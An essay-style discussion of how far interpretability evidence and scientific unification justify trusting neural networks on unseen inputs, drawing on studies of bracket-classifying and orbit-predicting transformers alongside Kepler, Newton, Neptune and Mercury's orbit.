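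### Predicting which rule a network has learned

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs by studying it only on familiar ones. This is harder than counterfactual simulation, which requires the new input.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every string either was properly nested, like (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like ((. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. To find out which rule each network had learned, they tested it on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, like )(. A network that only counts brackets would accept these strings, and one that checks nesting would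 reject them.

This deliberately recreates the cat-photo problem, and the networks did differ on the new strings. All of them were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but 66 accepted every new string, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18 used a third, unintended rule, accepting strings that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer on half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

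The researchers looked for signs of the nesting rule in the networks' *attention heads*, components that control how strongly each earlier symbol influences the current step. Some heads distinguished positions where too many brackets had closed from all other positions. If a network had at least one head that did this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings, the researchers predicted it would follow the nesting rule. Of the two- and three-layer networks they flagged, 96% rejected most of the new strings. The test missed about a third of the networks that did so.

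When the researchers held back networks at random, training settings such as the number of layers predicted the rule better than the attention heads did, with an AUC-ROC of 0.95 compared with 0.85. But when they held back every network with a particular combination of settings, the score for the settings fell to 0.54, close to chance, while the attention heads still scored 0.73. The internal evidence therefore still had some predictive value on an unfamiliar kind of network, though 0.73 is too low to rely on for anything important.

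A second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network should move the main verb's auxiliary, "does", to the front, but one that has learned to move the first auxiliary will move "doesn't". Both rules fit the training sentences. Here too, networks with a head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary were more likely to follow the correct rule. Of these networks, 76% did, while the published figures imply that about two thirds of all 79 did. Using the head to predict a network's behaviour is therefore a modest improvement on guessing that every network follows the correct rule.

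### Whether the pattern has to be a cause

Li and colleagues then disabled the attention patterns in the bracket networks by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. If the patterns implement the nesting rule, this should make the networks worse at rejecting badly nested strings. This happened in networks with heads that always favoured the positions with too many closing brackets. But other heads favoured either these positions or the other kind, depending on how the string ended. Networks with these heads also tended to follow the nesting rule, but they followed it better with the patterns disabled, so the patterns were a sign of rule-following even though they interfered with it.

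The way the researchers classified the heads weakens this result. They found the interference when they classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings, but they had based their predictions on behaviour on familiar strings. When they classified heads that way, disabling attention tended to make networks with either type of head worse. This may be because a quarter of the heads that switched with the ending on familiar strings consistently favoured the violations on new ones. In the question task, disabling the heads that predicted the correct rule changed the networks' behaviour by less than one percentage point on average. That suggests the heads don't cause the networks to follow the rule, but other parts of the network could have taken over.

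Even so, the experiments count against the claim that only causal mechanisms can justify extrapolation. A falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, even though it doesn't cause one. Li and colleagues defend this approach by appealing to *instrumentalism*, the view that science aims to predict what we observe and need not describe the hidden reality behind it. They note that geneticists also learn from correlations, such as the one between red hair and how people respond to painkillers.

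However, they could establish their correlation only by training many networks and checking each one on the new strings. Using that correlation to predict how the next network will behave is simple induction, with networks in place of patients. A company with one large model doesn't have many networks to learn from, and on a task it can't check, it could not tell which of its models had behaved well. A sign that only correlates with good behaviour can also easily become unreliable. Pushing up a barometer's needle doesn't improve the weather, and in the same way, developers who rewarded networks for having the right attention pattern might get the pattern without the rule.

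A pattern can therefore predict a behaviour without causing it, but people need some reason to expect the two to keep occurring together in the new case. Physics provides that reason for the barometer. For the attention heads, Li and colleagues offer only conjectures, such as that the heads are a by-product of learning to check nesting. A causal mechanism is a safer basis for prediction because researchers have tested its connection to the behaviour, although only in the cases they examined.

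### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Some researchers want to replace such judgments with proofs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 17 million possible inputs. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, so the largest number usually dominates, and then copy the number that gets the most attention.

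The researchers used this explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value. They assumed that any part of the network they could not explain did as much damage as possible. If the network still got an input right under that assumption, they could count that input as correct in the proof.

A proof that runs the network on every input needs about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and establishes the full 99.92%. A proof that uses part of the explanation needs about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees 95.3%. Proofs that use more of the explanation need about 2²¹ but guarantee at most about 70%. The networks are the same in each case, but the guarantee gets weaker because the explanation isn't exactly right, and the small errors in its parts could in principle all push the answer in the wrong direction. Gross and colleagues consider the build-up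 of this unexplained "noise" a key obstacle to proofs about larger networks.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses such proofs to grade explanations. A better explanation should yield a higher guaranteed accuracy from a shorter proof. This test is demanding, and it gives a precise meaning to the complaint that an explanation is incomplete. But the guarantee covers only a range of inputs that somebody has specified in advance, and it requires a formal definition of the right answer. Both are easy to provide when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but not when it is to review the safety of a complicated machine.

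Interpretability researchers often claim that a small part of a network, called a *circuit*, is responsible for a certain behaviour. They usually check this by comparing the circuit's outputs with the whole network's on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use a program to search a given region for any input on which the two differ by more than a set amount. If the program proves that there is none, the outputs stay within that amount of each other for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. In their experiments on image networks, circuits found by sampling could fail after even tiny changes to the image.

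Their method extends an explanation beyond the tested inputs, but usually not far, since each region is typically a small neighbourhood around a known input. It also establishes only that the circuit gives nearly the same output as the network, not that the output is right.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. Their method approximates the distribution of values in each layer in turn, starting from the inputs. For the same amount of computation, its squared error was in some cases over 100 times smaller than that of sampling, and its advantage was larger for rarer events. This could matter for safety because a test on 10,000 inputs will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million. But most of these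 results are for random, untrained networks with inputs from a known bell-shaped distribution. The method also gives estimates rather than worst-case guarantees, so a network outside the theory's conditions could behave differently.

### What shows that the same mechanism is at work

The extrapolator's circle is easier to break for networks than for people and rats, because researchers can run a network on a new input and examine its internal mechanisms. Counterfactual simulation does this. Much like comparative process tracing, it compares the familiar and unfamiliar cases at a stage that matters, without requiring the right answer in the unfamiliar case. It can't show in advance that a network can be trusted on inputs nobody has seen yet, but it could warn users as those inputs arrive.

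However, researchers also have to trust their reading of the network's internal activity, which they learned to read in the tested domain. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a translation model. If all the doctors in its training data are men and all the men are doctors, a neuron that makes the translation masculine could be responding to either, and no familiar input can show which. The paper also describes a real case in which researchers found a feature that tracked a model's refusals in chat conversations but did not carry over to ordinary web text. Researchers who use internal activity to predict untested behaviour therefore still have to trust something beyond the tested domain, because they need to know that the activity means the same thing on the new input.

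Counterfactual simulation offers a partial defence by copying the activity from the new prompt back into familiar prompts, where researchers know what effect it should have. If the activity no longer has a definite meaning, the answers will be inconsistent and the method will flag the problem. It would be less likely to detect a new meaning that happened to produce the expected answers.

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could become a form of evaluation, alongside tests of a model's outputs, if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They grade four common families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. They rate attention patterns lowest and say these patterns are not predictive at all. That seems too harsh, since Li and colleagues used attention patterns to make predictions about hundreds of networks, and many of the predictions were correct.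 But those networks were small and trained on artificial tasks. Lee and colleagues are also right that researchers should state in advance what would prove an interpretation wrong.

A serious doubt is that explanations of large models leave too much out. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. These features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activity they studied, leaving up to about a third unexplained. They also said they had no rigorous way to check whether the features reflect what the model computes. The unexplained part might determine the answer on an unfamiliar input even if it doesn't matter on familiar ones.

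Huang and colleagues reply that even partial knowledge improves predictions, and their results support this. That may be enough for someone deciding which of a model's answers to double-check, but not for someone who needs a guarantee. Gross and colleagues proved guarantees for a tiny network with a nearly complete explanation, and even there the unexplained parts considerably reduced the accuracy they could guarantee.

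People also object that most successes come from toy networks. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work and applies to one simple task. Huang and colleagues worked with a real language model, but on tasks with short answers and mostly simple mechanisms. Li and colleagues mention a more encouraging case from 2026, in which Gurnee and colleagues studied how a language model performs a counting task. They inspected the model's attention patterns, predicted a specific way it would fail, and built a "visual illusion" that made it fail. As with aspirin and strokes, the mechanism was most useful for showing where a success would not carry over.

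The hardest doubt to answer concerns mechanisms that are inactive in the tested domain. When Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns in their bracket networks, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but behaviour on new strings often changed greatly. They suspect that the networks contain backup mechanisms that can handle familiar strings but become unreliable elsewhere. Hadad and colleagues give a simple example of such redundancy in a toy network with six parts, where the first part alone always gives the network's output, and so do the second and fourth together. Someone who found either circuit could prove that it matches the network on every input and still not know about the other. The networks that judged new strings by their first bracket are more worrying, because nothing in their behaviour on familiar strings revealed that rule.

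Researchers can look for hidden mechanisms by disabling the known one and seeing what takes over. They may also be able to prevent some hidden mechanisms, because the first-bracket rule survived only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small and tends to remove parts a network doesn't need. But a search can miss a hidden mechanism. Checking each new input gives researchers a better chance of catching it, because the answer it produces may bypass the step they are watching.

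## Unification: one law or many rules of thumb

Hidden mechanisms would matter less if a network handled every input by the same rule, because each correct answer would be evidence about all the others. Good scientific theories often provide this kind of evidence through *unification*, which means deriving many different facts from a few principles.

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argues that science explains things by unifying them. Gases, for example, follow one law about pressure, volume and temperature, another about how fast they diffuse, and a third about how much heat it takes to warm them. These seemingly unrelated laws all follow, at least approximately, if a gas consists of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. The same mechanics also yields Kepler's laws for the planets and Galileo's law for falling bodies. Someone who accepts mechanics therefore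 has to take one thing as given instead of five.

Anyone can join five laws with the word "and" and call the result a single law. Friedman answers that a real unification, unlike this one, doesn't split into parts that people could accept separately, on separate evidence. He admits that he has little to say about what it means to accept a law separately.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* discusses Friedman's account together with that of the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who counts patterns of argument instead of laws. On Kitcher's view, a theory unifies if scientists can derive many facts by reusing a few patterns, but the patterns must also limit what can be derived. "God wanted it to happen, so it happened" fails this requirement because it could be used to explain any fact or its opposite.

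Friedman and Kitcher were writing about explanation, and a theory can make the world easier to understand without correctly predicting new cases. The example of Kepler and Newton shows why unification also helps with extrapolation.

### Kepler's rules and Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found three rules that describe very accurately how the planets move. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. These rules apply to planets and don't explain how a stone falls or why the sea rises twice a day.

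Isaac Newton's law of gravitation applies to any two bodies. They attract each other with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's third rule follows in one step if the orbit is a circle. The Sun's pull gives the planet an acceleration of GM/r², where M is the Sun's mass. A body that goes round a circle in time T has an acceleration of 4π²r/T². Setting the two equal gives T² = (4π²/GM)r³, which is Kepler's rule. The derivation also shows where the rule goes slightly wrong. It treats the Sun as fixed, but a heavy planet moves the Sun a little, and for Jupiter this shortens the year by about two days in twelve years.

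The same law covers the stone and the Moon. A stone near the ground accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre, so its acceleration should be about 60² = 3,600 times smaller, or 0.0027. Calculating the acceleration from the Moon's distance and the length of the month gives the same figure. The law also accounts for the tides, because the Moon pulls the near side of the Earth harder than the far side and so stretches the oceans. This difference in pull shrinks with the cube of the distance, so the Sun raises a tide less than half as high as the Moon does, even though it pulls the Earth about 180 times as hard.

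A unified law leaves little room for a separate rule in the next case. If someone changed the exponent in Newton's law of gravitation from 2 to 2.1 to fit a new observation, the predicted acceleration of the Moon would be a third too small. By contrast, a surprise about the tides would not affect Kepler's rules, which cover only the motion of the planets. Each success of a unified law therefore supports the others, and an exception in a new case would need its own explanation.

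### Whether unity is evidence or a preference

Myrvold (2003), in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, argues that unification can add support for a theory even for someone who has no preference for unified theories. He is answering the objection that scientists simply like such theories and that their taste is no guide to nature. A unified theory makes separate facts informative about each other. Given Newton's law, anyone who times a falling stone and knows the distance to the Moon can work out how long a month should be. If that prediction is right, it supports the theory as any correct prediction would.

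Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, in *Unification and Surprise*, think that this leaves out part of the support. They follow the 19th-century philosopher William Whewell, who was struck that a law Newton could get from Kepler's third rule also explained the other two, although nobody had seen a connection. On their account, finding a unified theory is evidence if scientists had good reason to doubt that one existed. Call a theory correct if it agrees with all the data that anyone could collect in its domain, including data nobody has collected yet. Let p be the initial probability that the correct theory is unified, and let s be the probability that some unified theory would fit the existing data even if the correct one is not unified. Once scientists find a unified theory that fits, the probability that the correct theory is unified becomes

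p / (p + (1 − p)s).

In a numerical example from the paper, p is about 0.18 and s is 0.1, so the result is 0.69. After a small deduction for the chance that a second unified theory also fits, the probability that the scientists have found the correct one is 0.66. If a unified theory were certain to turn up anyway, s would be 1 and the probability would stay at 0.18.

Conspiracy theories unify a great deal, but their builders have so much freedom that s is close to 1. Castellani and colleagues also give a more respectable example. Some prehistorians linked the spread of the Indo-European languages to the spread of farming from Anatolia, and others to horse riding on the Eurasian steppe. Both stories were attractively simple, but the evidence was so sparse that a careful scholar could be expected to find a simple story that fitted it. Recent genetic studies have cast doubt on both.

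Under the formula, a determined sceptic who starts with p at 0.001 still ends up at only 0.01 with the same s. But scientists need only a modest initial openness to unity, because most of their eventual confidence in it can come from the evidence.

Cartwright, who holds that regularities depend on a stable arrangement of parts, is a sceptic of another kind. She thinks the world may be "dappled", a patchwork in which different laws hold in different places. One of her examples is a banknote blowing about in a city square. Physicists assume that it obeys Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, once they add the force of the wind to that of gravity. But nobody has a model from which to calculate the wind's force on a floppy piece of paper. Physicists can only infer that force from the note's motion, which assumes the law they want to support. In *Reply*, Cartwright proposes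 that a theory applies only as far as the models that connect it to concrete situations. She accepts that the evidence doesn't settle whether the world is dappled.

In *For Fundamentalism*, Hoefer objects that this limit comes close to believing a law only where someone has already shown it holds, which would rule out extrapolation. The same few kinds of particle make up things inside and outside the laboratory. A hydrogen atom in a measuring instrument is much like one in a living room, so the simplest assumption is that the same laws govern both. Cartwright answers that the two atoms are subject to different influences. She would extend a theory to any situation where its concepts can describe everything relevant, which allows more extrapolation than Hoefer's objection suggests.

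Cartwright's and Hoefer's positions on extrapolation are closer than they look. Cartwright agrees that masses always attract each other, so the Earth pulls on the banknote. Hoefer doesn't expect anyone to derive the note's path from fundamental physics. Unification therefore supports trusting the law of gravity in the square, but not a prediction of where the note will land, because that also depends on forces the law doesn't cover. Hoefer himself says that gravity is a favourable example, because nothing can be shielded from it. Even for gravity, unification didn't guarantee correct predictions, since Newton's law turned out to be slightly wrong about Mercury's orbit.

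### A network that predicts orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns something like Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict what came next in 10 million simulated sequences. Each sequence listed the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at intervals of either a week or six months.

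The model accurately predicted the positions of planets in solar systems that were not in its training data. Its R², which measures how much of the variation a prediction captures, was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the planet's last known position.

A network could reach such a score by learning a *world model*, an internal representation of the states and rules that generate the data, rather than surface patterns. In Newton's theory, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, and it determines the force on each planet. So Vafa and colleagues *fine-tuned* the network (trained it a little further on a new task) to predict this force, using the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points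 were poor.

They repeated the test with the strength of the force, using 10,000 simulated systems. For each test system, they also gave the network the true force at two moments. The masses don't change along an orbit, so the network only had to infer the effect of distance. They then used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five random samples of the network's predictions.

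| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's predictions (F is proportional to …) |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

All five formulas are wrong, no two are alike, and three don't include the distance. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave the true state to a very simple method that predicts the force by looking up the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law every time.

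The five formulas all come from one fine-tuned network, so it can't literally contain five laws of gravity. If its predictions follow no simple formula, a search for short formulas will return whatever happens to fit each sample. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network had no single law of force, but weaker evidence about what it had instead. Vafa and colleagues cautiously write that the network extrapolates "as if" it constructed a different law for each sample.

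One could also object that the training data contained almost no information about the planet's mass, which appears in the formula but hardly affects the planet's own orbit. To address this, Vafa and colleagues trained another network on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. The recovered formula, m₁/e^r, was still wrong. It gets weaker with distance, but exponentially instead of as the inverse square, and it ignores the other mass.

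### The inductive bias probe

A network might have a good world model and still be bad at predicting one particular quantity. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. They fine-tune many copies of a network, each on a different small dataset, and look at how the copies extrapolate. The labels in each dataset are arbitrary except that inputs in the same state always get the same label. If the network has learned the state, each copy should also give the same label to new inputs that share a state.

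The simplest setting for the probe is the *lattice*, in which a marker starts on the first of several squares in a row and moves left, moves right or stays put. The network reads a list of moves and learns to predict a legal next move. The state is the square the marker is on. Suppose the researchers take four copies of the network and, for each copy, randomly label every square 0 or 1. After fine-tuning, the copies might label three new lists of moves as follows (these numbers are made up).

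| Moves | Square | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| right, right, left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right, right | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One measure is how well the network *respects* state. The lists "right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2, so every copy should give them the same label. Three of the four copies do. The other measure is how well the network *distinguishes* states. Lists that end on different squares should get different labels about half the time, because the labels are random. Here "right" and "right, right" get different labels in two of the four copies, as expected, but "right, right, left" and "right, right" do in only one. Both measures are necessary, because a network that gave every input the same label would respect state perfectly and distinguish nothing. Vafa and colleagues rescale the results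 so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

For orbits, where the state is a set of continuous quantities, a version of the probe compares how similar the predictions are with how similar they should be. The transformer did badly, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical states.

They also tested five types of network on a lattice with five squares and on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing tiles on 64 squares. One type was the transformer, and the other four read a sequence step by step and carry forward a running summary. The networks received only lists of moves, not the state of the board. After training, every network's top prediction was a legal move every time on the lattice and more than 99% of the time in Othello. The table gives the networks' results on the probe.

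| Network | Lattice: respects state | Lattice: distinguishes states | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The model thus played perfectly on the lattice but tracked the marker's square only fairly weakly. The results got worse as Vafa and colleagues added squares. In Othello, training on the game did not improve the transformer on either measure. An untrained transformer scored about the same on respecting state (0.71) and higher on distinguishing states (0.84).

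Vafa and colleagues plausibly suggest that the networks learned enough about the board to predict legal moves. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same legal moves, and a network that only has to predict moves doesn't need to tell them apart. All five types of network were worse at distinguishing such boards than boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often put tiles in the wrong places, but the board it drew often allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

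But the transformers trained on Othello moves had learned a good deal about the board. On the new task of deciding which player had more tiles, a transformer with that training was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without it. The probe measures how a network extrapolates from only 100 examples, and a network can contain information about the board without using it to extrapolate from so little data.

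### The better predictor was the less Newtonian one

A model could predict the orbits in the main experiment without learning about gravity. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on each other, so Kepler's rules described the data exactly. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that three changes were enough to make a transformer learn about forces anyway.

Liu and colleagues first changed how the network receives positions, giving it the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins are as unrelated for the network as distant ones, so it has to learn the layout of space from the data. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only a blurred map, in which a circular orbit became four fuzzy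 clouds. A network that can't measure distances accurately can't calculate a force that depends on them. They also found, in a simpler setting, that doubling the number of bins requires more than twice as much data for an equally good map.

This created another problem, because the network predicted orbits step by step from its own earlier predictions, and small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew off. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits more accurately than the version with bins, regardless of how much training data was used.

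Even so, it did not become Newtonian until they limited how far back it could look. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's next position depends only on its last two positions and the force acting on it. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration due to the sun's pull. A network that sees only two positions has to work out a, or something equivalent, to predict the next one. A network that sees 100 positions has an alternative, which is to fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve.

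Liu and colleagues found both solutions. They tested how accurately they could read various quantities from a network's internal activity using a linear formula. With a context of two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, and the properties of the ellipse less well, at about 0.9. With a context of 100 positions, R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force. A network doesn't necessarily use every quantity that can be read from it, but the reversal makes it likely that the two networks worked differently.

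The network with the long context also made better long-range predictions. This is not surprising, because fitting an ellipse to 100 points averages out their noise, while a calculation from two points carries its errors into the next step. But the more accurate network was also the less Newtonian one, so a developer who compared the two by their test scores would have chosen the one that fits ellipses. More test data of the same kind would have led to the same choice.

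The choice could matter outside the tested domain. Suppose a collision knocks a planet onto a new orbit. Two steps later, the short-context network's input contains only positions from the new orbit, so it should predict correctly. The long-context network's input still includes dozens of positions from the old ellipse, and it would presumably fit a single curve to both orbits. Liu and colleagues also speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

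It would also be too generous to say that the short-context network discovered Newton's law. Every orbit in its training data was around a sun of the same mass. If the mass had varied, as it did in the experiment by Vafa and colleagues, two positions would not have been enough to work out the sun's pull. Nobody tested the network on falling stones or tides. It had learned how a planet accelerates at each distance from one particular sun, which is a more local rule than Kepler's but not a more unified one. The researchers had chosen the context length because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. In a subject without an established theory, they would not have known which restriction to impose.

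### Shared structure and bags of heuristics

Fitting ellipses is at least a single method for all planets. A network could also get good results from a *bag of heuristics*, a large collection of rough rules that each cover some of the inputs. To add 47 and 36, for example, one rule could narrow the answer to between 70 and 88, another could give the last digit as 3, and a third could put the answer at 80 or more because the last digits add up to more than 9. Together they give 83. Such a collection can be very accurate on two-digit numbers and useless on ten-digit ones, and success on some sums is weak evidence about sums that fall under other rules. Vafa and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which researchers looked inside networks and described what they found as bags of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues studied language models doing arithmetic, and jylin04 and colleagues studied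 a network trained on Othello.

The small network that adds by rotation, however, used one method for all its inputs, perhaps because it trained for a long time on a single task with a neat solution.

There is also evidence that larger networks combine scattered facts. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, although the fine-tuning data never named it. This resembles unification in Friedman's sense, because one fact accounts for many distances. Models did not do this reliably, especially smaller ones.

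*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) compares which items different networks treat as similar, and finds that more capable networks tend to agree more, even when one was trained on text and the other on images. It suggests that networks are converging on a shared model of the reality behind their data. If so, the structure they share is less likely to be an accident of one network's training. But the agreement between text and image networks was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and networks can also agree because they have similar designs and data. Even if all the long-context networks in the orbit experiments converged on ellipses, that would not help them predict the tides.

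Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Vafa and colleagues, found evidence against shared structure in large language models. Chemists can write the same molecule in several notations, and the models' predictions changed with the notation. This is a failure to respect state, like giving different labels to two lists of moves that end on the same square.

### From toy networks to large language models

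Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the force test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces. Newer models may well do better, and even these three could have stated Newton's law if asked.

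When a large language model recognises a problem about gravity, writes down Newton's law and calculates with it, it is using a unification that physicists have already tested. Its user can check the steps and has the same grounds for trust as anyone else who uses the law. This is an advantage over a network trained only on orbits, but it is limited to problems where a theory exists and the model recognises which one applies.

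The orbit experiments are also weak evidence about whether large models unify phenomena by themselves, because those networks were trained only on planets and had nothing to unify them with. Newton had stones, planets, the Moon and the tides to bring together. Large models learn from data about nearly everything, so a shared rule would help them with many tasks at once, but they also have room to store many separate rules.

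The point about evidence does carry over. Near-perfect accuracy was compatible with a blurred map of space, a fitted ellipse and an incomplete Othello board, and a larger network's test score is no better as evidence of what the network has learned. Performing many tasks doesn't help either, because a single set of weights can contain a thousand unrelated rules, much as "and" can join five unrelated laws. And because a large network can fit almost any data, its success on many tasks is not surprising in the way that Castellani and colleagues require.

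It would be more surprising if one compact part of a network served many different tasks. Researchers could look for this by changing that part and checking whether the answers to all the tasks change as a shared rule predicts. If altering a model's internal record of a planet's mass changed its answers about orbits, tides and falling stones by the right amounts, that would be good evidence that the model uses a single law. It would also be a reason to trust the model's answer to a further question about gravity that depended on the same record.

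## Novel predictions and what success proves

Unification is one reason to trust a theory in new cases. Another is that the theory has been right about facts nobody used to build it. In 1846, for example, Newton's law of gravitation led astronomers to Neptune, a planet nobody had known about.

A fact has *temporal novelty* for a theory if nobody knew it when scientists built the theory. It has *use-novelty* if scientists did not use it to build the theory, even if they knew it. If they did use it, the theory merely *accommodates* it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), early accounts relied on temporal novelty, but this made the strength of evidence depend implausibly on when somebody happened to make an observation. Most philosophers now care more about *use-novel predictions*, which are correct predictions of facts with use-novelty.

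The philosopher Patrick Maher explained the difference with a coin. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. Another writes down 100 results in advance, the last of them heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both lists match the first 99 tosses and end in heads, but almost anyone would rather bet with the second person. The first person has only repeated results they had already seen, which doesn't show that they can predict a toss. The second person's chance of guessing all 99 by luck was about 1 in 600 billion billion billion, so they probably have a method that works, and it will probably work once more.

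A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit known facts whether or not it is true. Measurements contain errors, so a curve that passes through every measured point also fits the errors, which makes it worse at predicting the next point. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, describe successful prediction as a sign that scientists have avoided this mistake, known as overfitting.

Some philosophers have doubted that prediction matters. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason is what makes the hypothesis more credible. Accommodation can also be harmless. If a teacher calculates a class's average test score from the students' scores, the average is certainly right even though the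 teacher made it fit the data.

These examples suggest that how strongly a fit with the facts supports a theory depends on how likely the theory would be to fit them if it were false. The average calculated from the scores could not have fitted them if it were wrong. A false theory with many adjustable parts could easily fit the facts it was built on, but would probably get other facts wrong.

### Neptune, Vulcan and Mercury

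By the 1840s, the planet Uranus had strayed measurably from the path astronomers had calculated for it. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law was right and that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He had to work backwards from the pull to the planet, whereas astronomers normally calculated the pull of a planet they could see. To reduce the number of unknowns, he assumed the planet orbited in roughly the same plane as the Earth and was about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin looked where Le Verrier had told him to and found Neptune within about 1° of the calculated position.

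Le Verrier correctly predicted where Neptune would be in the sky, but he got its orbit wrong. He predicted a planet with about twice Neptune's mass that took 217 years to go round the Sun, while Neptune takes 165. The errors partly cancelled, because a heavier planet further away can pull on Uranus about as hard as a lighter one closer in. He could work out where the planet was from the direction of the pull, but anyone using his orbit to find Neptune sixty years later would have pointed the telescope at the wrong part of the sky.

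Le Verrier then applied the same method to Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the known planets explains most of this movement but leaves about 43 arcseconds per century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that one or more unseen bodies were orbiting inside Mercury's path. An amateur astronomer soon reported seeing such a planet cross the Sun, and it was named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, including during eclipses, but it does not exist.

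The explanation was that Newton's law is slightly wrong. According to Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, each orbit should turn by an extra angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is Newton's constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance from the Sun, and e a measure of how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds. Nobody could have adjusted the formula to get this result, because astronomers and physicists had measured every quantity in it for other reasons.

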